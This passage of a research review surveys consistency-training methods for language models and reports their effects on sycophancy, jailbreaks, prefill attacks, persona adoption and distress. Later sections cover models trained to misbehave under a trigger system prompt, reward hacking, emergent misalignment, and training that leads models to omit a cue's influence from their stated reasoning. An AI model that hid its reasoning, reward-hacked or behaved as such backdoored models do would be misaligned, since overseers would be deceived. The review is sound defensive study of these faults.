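| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% / 61.0% | 64.0% / 58.6% | 61.7% / 61.6% |
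| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% / 76.9% | 82.4% / 77.7% | 80.0% / 78.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% / 65.9% | 73.3% / 66.5% | 74.0% / 66.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% / 81.4% | 80.1% / 83.3% | 79.5% / 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% / 90.3% | 86.7% / 87.8% | 89.2% / 89.1% |

BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy by similar amounts on the open Gemma models, 10 to 15 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial Google model, was already less sycophantic and improved by 3.2 points with BCT and 0.7 with ACT.

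The model's own responses were better targets than an older model's. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on responses from the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini's accuracy on unmodified questions fell to 66.4%, and it became more sycophantic.

The jailbreak results favoured BCT. Irpan and colleagues trained only on examples in which the original model refused the clean request but complied with the wrapped one. They measured how often jailbreaks succeeded on two sets of harmful requests, and how often the model still answered harmless requests that look harmful. The table gives averages for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

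| Training | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 93.8% |
| ACT | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| BCT | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| ACT and BCT together | 6.6% | 75.7% |

BCT blocked most of the jailbreaks, but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests. The size of that increase is uncertain, because the two sets of harmless requests contained only 191 prompts. Irpan and colleagues also chose the training settings using a score that combined safety and helpfulness, and some other BCT settings improved safety less but caused fewer unnecessary refusals.

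Adding ACT to BCT made no clear difference. ACT's best weight was 10⁻⁴, compared with 1 for BCT, so BCT's gradients may have dominated the combined training.

ACT's performance varied between models. On ClearHarm, one of the two sets of harmful requests, it reduced jailbreak success from 71.3% to 13.5% on Gemma 2 27B but only from 76.4% to 56.3% on Gemma 3 27B. BCT reduced it to 3.5% and 11.0%, respectively.

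The test jailbreaks included kinds absent from training, but nobody searched for new ones that would defeat the trained models. Such a search could find more failures, as with robust accuracy in image classifiers, so 5.7% is a minimum estimate of what an attacker could achieve.

### Better behaviour with a larger activation distance

BCT improved behaviour without bringing the hidden representations closer to their clean targets. Irpan and colleagues tracked the BCT loss and the activation distance while training Gemma 3 4B to be less sycophantic. The distance rose under BCT and fell under ACT, although ACT barely changed the BCT loss. Yet the two methods reduced sycophancy by nearly the same amount.

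They wrote that they had been wrong to expect either that consistent activations would be too difficult to train or that ACT would clearly outperform BCT. ACT was at best slightly better than BCT, though it tended to cause fewer unnecessary refusals.

The distance could have risen without clean and wrapped representations moving apart within the trained model. The ACT loss compares wrapped activations in the model being trained with clean activations in the original model, so it can increase when training shifts the activations for both prompts by the same amount. Suppose an activation is 0 on the clean prompt and 1 on the wrapped one, and training adds 2 to each. The difference between the prompts is still 1, but the squared distance from the original clean activation rises from 1 to 9. To measure whether the representations moved apart, researchers would need to run both prompts through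 the trained model and compare their activations.

The result still shows that BCT can correct an answer without reproducing the original clean activations. This may be because some hidden changes do not affect the output, or because later layers learned to respond differently to the same changes.

### Attention and MLP targets

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, added two internal targets, one for each main part of a transformer layer. Attention gathers information from earlier tokens. Each attention head gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights sum to 1, so they form a distribution. Attention consistency training (AttCT) penalises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the clean and wrapped weights:

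loss_AttCT = average over l, heads and t of JS(A_0(x), A_θ(x')).

The second part, the MLP, processes each token separately. MLP consistency training (MLPCT) compares the vectors m inside this part, just after the activation function:

loss_MLPCT = average over l and t of [1 − cos(m_θ(x'), m_0(x))].

The subscript 0 marks the original model. Both methods train only small additions to the attention weights and leave the MLP weights frozen. MLPCT must therefore change what attention passes to the MLP.

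Gautam and colleagues measured sycophancy as how much more often a model chose a wrong answer when that answer was suggested than when it wasn't. The table shows how much of this difference remained after training, averaged over five open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters.

| Training | What it matches | Held-out questions | MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | Responses | 78% | 95% |
| ACT | Residual stream | 4% | 3% |
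| MLPCT | MLP activations | 19% | 10% |
| AttCT | Attention weights | 1.9% | 8.5% |

All three internal methods did far better than BCT on these questions, whereas Irpan and colleagues had found ACT and BCT about equally effective. But sycophancy remained common on a separate test of agreement with users' stated views, where the four methods reduced the average agreement rate only from 90% to between 78% and 84%.

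The jailbreak results also differ between the two studies. In the earlier study, BCT reduced jailbreak success from 76.4% to 11.0%. Gautam and colleagues found that on Gemma 3 27B, BCT changed jailbreak success on ClearHarm from 49% to 51%, while AttCT reduced it to 24%. On Qwen3 4B, however, AttCT raised it from 6% to 27%.

Differences in training may explain much of this disagreement. Irpan and colleagues updated the attention weights themselves and tuned the learning rate for each method, while Gautam and colleagues trained small additions to those weights and had fewer jailbreak examples. The two studies also used different sets of jailbreaks, so neither shows whether response matching or activation matching is better in general.

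### Altered text after the prompt

A loss that compares only the prompt's activations gives no useful training signal when the altered text comes after the prompt. In a prefill attack, for example, the attacker supplies the opening words of the model's response so that the model continues in the same direction. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the prompt's activations are identical with and without the attack.

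Gautam and colleagues measured how much prefill attacks raised compliance with 50 harmful requests.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 36% |
| ACT | 50% | 80% |
| AttCT | 46% | 36% |
| BCT | 0% | 0% |
| BCT with MLPCT | 0% | 0% |

BCT can act on the altered text because its loss covers the positions where the model continues the response. In this experiment, it pulled the prediction at each of those positions towards the original model's prediction for the start of a clean response. The training also included some ordinary refusal examples, so matching may not account for all of the improvement. The rise to 80% with ACT is hard to explain, since ACT's loss should already be zero before training begins.

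Internal matching also has a weak target when the problem develops over a long conversation. Gemma 3 27B produces increasingly distressed text when a user keeps rejecting its answers. Gautam and colleagues tested this on ordinary user requests and mathematical puzzles, with 20 rejections in a row. An automated judge scored the distress in each response, and the table gives the share of conversations that had reached a high score by the last turn.

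| Training | Ordinary requests | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.4% | 89.3% |
| Ordinary instruction examples | 78.4% | 46.7% |
| BCT | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ACT | 89.6% | 86.7% |
| AttCT | 84.8% | 90.7% |
| MLPCT | 88.8% | 94.7% |

The clean prompt contains only the original question, so nothing in it corresponds to the model's rejected answers or the user's replies. BCT avoids this problem by using a calm response as its target. On ordinary requests, the internal methods made distress more frequent, but so did training on unrelated instructions. Some of the increase may therefore come from fine-tuning in general.

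BCT also appeared to stop the model from adopting a person's identity when given a series of harmless biographical facts about them. Gautam and colleagues trained on facts about one historical figure and tested on facts about 44 real and fictional people. With 32 facts about a harmful figure, the original model adopted the identity 93% of the time. BCT and MLPCT reduced this to 0%, AttCT to 49% and ACT to 39%.

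The 0% figures are weaker evidence than they appear. The training questions included the four test questions, so BCT and MLPCT may have partly taught the model fixed answers to them. When the facts described harmless people, MLPCT lowered the average score for how well the model's values matched human ones from 90 to 60, while BCT raised it to 100.

### The corrections inside the model

To compare what the methods had learned, Gautam and colleagues examined Gemma 3 4B on 300 sycophancy prompts. For each method, they calculated the average change that training made to the activations at the last prompt token:

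Δ = average over prompts of [h_trained(x') − h_original(x')].

The changes from ACT, AttCT and MLPCT pointed in similar directions. Their average cosine similarity at layer 13 was about 0.75 in the attention output and 0.79 in the MLP output. BCT's change had a cosine similarity near zero with the others at that layer and between −0.22 and −0.45 in the MLP output at layer 28. Training with any one of the three internal losses also reduced the other two, but training with BCT did not reduce these losses in the same way.

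The residual stream carried the effects of all four corrections. When Gautam and colleagues added one of the learned changes to the original model and then cancelled the shift it caused in the residual stream at a later layer, nearly all of its effect on the answer disappeared. They also copied a single residual activation at layer 26 from the ACT model into the original model. This corrected 78% of the answers on prompts where the original model had given the user's wrong suggestion and the ACT model had answered correctly.

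The evidence that the internal methods learned a common correction is fairly strong, because it combines the loss measurements with changes to the model's computation. There is weaker evidence that BCT learned a different solution, because BCT barely affected sycophancy on Gemma 3 4B in the same study. The suggestion's effect on MMLU was 52.0 percentage points before training and 52.4 afterwards, so BCT's different direction may reflect a failed correction. The earlier experiment on the same model is more informative, because BCT worked there even though the activation distance rose.

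In a separate test, Gautam and colleagues compared jailbreak prompts that led to compliance with those that led to refusal. In all three models they tested, the jailbreak wrappers changed the attention activations substantially, but by nearly the same amount in both cases, so the size of the change did not predict whether a jailbreak would succeed.

Linear probes did better in two of three models when the researchers sampled 100 responses to a single jailbreak prompt. The probes could often use activations from the first ten tokens of a response to predict whether the model would comply. Part of this success may be trivial, since the opening words can already reveal a refusal.

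### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training restores the inner maximisation. It searches for a harmful change δ to a hidden layer, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, and trains the later layers to tolerate it, as Kumari and colleagues did when fine-tuning image classifiers. In a language model, h(x) is the layer's activations for a prompt x, and a good response replaces the label. Unlike ACT, the method does not pull the activations for wrapped prompts towards those for clean ones.

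Casper, Schulze and colleagues studied an untargeted version in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024), where the search raises the loss on the good response without aiming for any particular failure. They reported that, across image and text tasks, this method usually gave better robustness to unfamiliar attacks and better performance on clean data than adversarial training on inputs.

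Later that year, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues proposed a targeted version in *Targeted Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. The search now looks for a hidden change that makes a specific harmful response more likely:

δ = argmin over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of −log p(y_harmful | h(x) + δ).

Training then makes the good response more likely with that change present. They reported better resistance to jailbreaks with much less computation than an earlier adversarial-training method.

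A search over hidden activations can cover failures for which developers have no example prompts. As in image classifiers, though, the search is approximate and may find activations that no input could produce. It also gives no guarantee for longer or stranger prompts that move the activations by more than ε.

Irpan and colleagues cite latent adversarial training's need for an adversarial search as a disadvantage compared with consistency training. Neither their experiments nor those of Gautam and colleagues include latent adversarial training, so they do not show whether the extra search gives better protection than BCT or ACT.

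### When the clean behaviour is bad

BCT and ACT both assume that the model already behaves well on the clean prompt. If it doesn't, matching can spread the fault instead of correcting it, as it can with wrong clean predictions in image classifiers. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that consistency training could make a model consistently unsafe. They reduced this risk by keeping only jailbreak examples where the model refused the clean prompt.

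In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested the risk on 108 models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. They applied seven kinds of consistency training, including BCT and ACT. Most of the others train the model on answers it has chosen, checked or revised itself.

The effect of consistency training depended on the fault. It generally reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. It also generally reduced emergent misalignment, a broad pattern of harmful behaviour that can follow training on narrow harmful data, such as risky financial advice. The most effective methods reduced reward hacking in 80% of runs and emergent misalignment in 74% to 76%.

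Sycophancy usually became worse, falling in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method. These percentages do not show how large the changes were. The sycophantic models had learned to confirm users' answers from examples with correct answers, but the test used wrong ones. In the earlier experiments on ordinary models, by contrast, ACT and BCT reduced sycophancy.

Africa and Mani also derived the conditions under which choosing among a model's own answers strengthens a fault. When training draws k independent answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, selection lowers the share of bad answers if higher-scoring answers are less likely to be bad, and raises it if they are more likely to be bad, with the increase growing with k.

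For example, suppose 30% of answers are bad and training keeps the highest-scoring of three. If bad answers always score higher than good ones, the chosen answer is bad unless all three are good, so the share of bad answers rises to 1 − 0.7³ = 65.7%. If bad answers always score lower, the share falls to 0.3³ = 2.7%. If the score is unrelated to quality, the share stays at 30%.

In the experiments, training on the model's own answers without any selection accounted for much of the reduction in less stable faults, and selection was not the main cause of the improvements. Selection and self-revision contributed to the increase in sycophancy. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training tends to remove faults that appear only under some conditions and to strengthen those that persist across conditions.

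Copying clean behaviour can still be useful when developers have checked that behaviour. Gautam and colleagues studied models that had learned to behave harmfully only when given a particular system prompt, an instruction that precedes the user's message. The models almost never misbehaved without the prompt, but did so at rates of 28.9% to 40.4% with it in the main experiment. BCT used the models' own responses without the prompt as targets and reduced the rate to near zero. An equal amount of ordinary instruction training reduced it only partly.

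A training target that works well for one problem can work badly for another. After BCT had taught Gemma 3 27B to stay calm when users rejected its answers, Gautam and colleagues gave it biographical facts about harmful figures. The average score for how well its answers matched human values rose from 52.6 to 62.5 when the facts came before the question, but fell from 77.8 to 48.0 when they came after it. They suggest that the model had learned to cooperate calmly, including with the implied instruction to play a role.

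They also claim that this training made the model more vulnerable to jailbreaks, but their tables conflict. One table reports a rise from 0.49 to 0.87 as an increase in successful jailbreaks, and another reports it as an increase in refusals.

### Influence missing from the stated reasoning

BCT can also make a model less likely to mention a cue that still affects its answer. The clean prompt contains no cue, so the clean response never mentions one. Training the model to reproduce that response on the wrapped prompt therefore discourages both following the cue and mentioning it. If the model stops mentioning the cue but still follows it, people who read its written reasoning lose a sign of the cue's influence.

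Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, tested this with the open models Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B. They trained the models on questions accompanied by a cue, an argument for a wrong answer, then tested that cue and five others on harder questions. When adding a cue switched a model's answer to the suggested one, the model mentioned the cue substantially less often after BCT, both for the training cue and, on average, for the five new ones. Training on pairs of clean prompts did not have this effect, so ordinary fine-tuning does not explain it.

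Their alternative, rate matching consistency training (RMCT), matches only how often a chosen behaviour occurs. Let T(y) be 1 if response y selects the suggested answer and 0 otherwise. The model samples many responses to each version of the question. If p' is the average of T on the wrapped prompt and p is the average on the clean prompt, each wrapped response receives the reward

r(y) = −(p' − p)(T(y) − p').

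Suppose the model selects the suggested answer 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it. A response that selects it receives a reward of −0.35 × 0.60 = −0.21, and any other response receives +0.14. Reinforcement learning then makes the suggested answer less common. The reward doesn't depend on whether the response mentions the cue.

On Llama, RMCT and BCT reduced switching towards the suggested answer by about the same amount on the five new cues. On GPT-OSS, RMCT reduced switching on these cues, while BCT made no clear difference on average. On the training cue, BCT reduced switching more than RMCT in both models. RMCT did not significantly reduce mentions of any new cue, but it did reduce mentions of the training cue on GPT-OSS. RMCT trained on 64 questions and BCT on 2,048, but RMCT needed 128 responses to each of the two versions of every question, or 16,384 in total.

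The rate at which the model mentions the cue can fall even if the model isn't hiding the cue's influence. The model samples its answers, so some change by chance when the cue is present. Suppose the cue causes 20 switches and the model mentions it each time, while another 10 switches happen by chance without a mention. The mention rate is 20 out of 30, or 67%. If training removes 15 of the switches that the cue caused, the rate falls to 5 out of 15, or 33%. The Llama results make this less likely to explain the whole effect, because RMCT reduced switching by a similar amount without a significant fall in mentions.

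Imran and colleagues argue that ACT could cause the same problem, since clean activations also lack information about the cue, but they tested only BCT and RMCT. They used two small models and only multiple-choice questions. RMCT also leaves the hidden layers free to change, because its reward depends only on the final answer.
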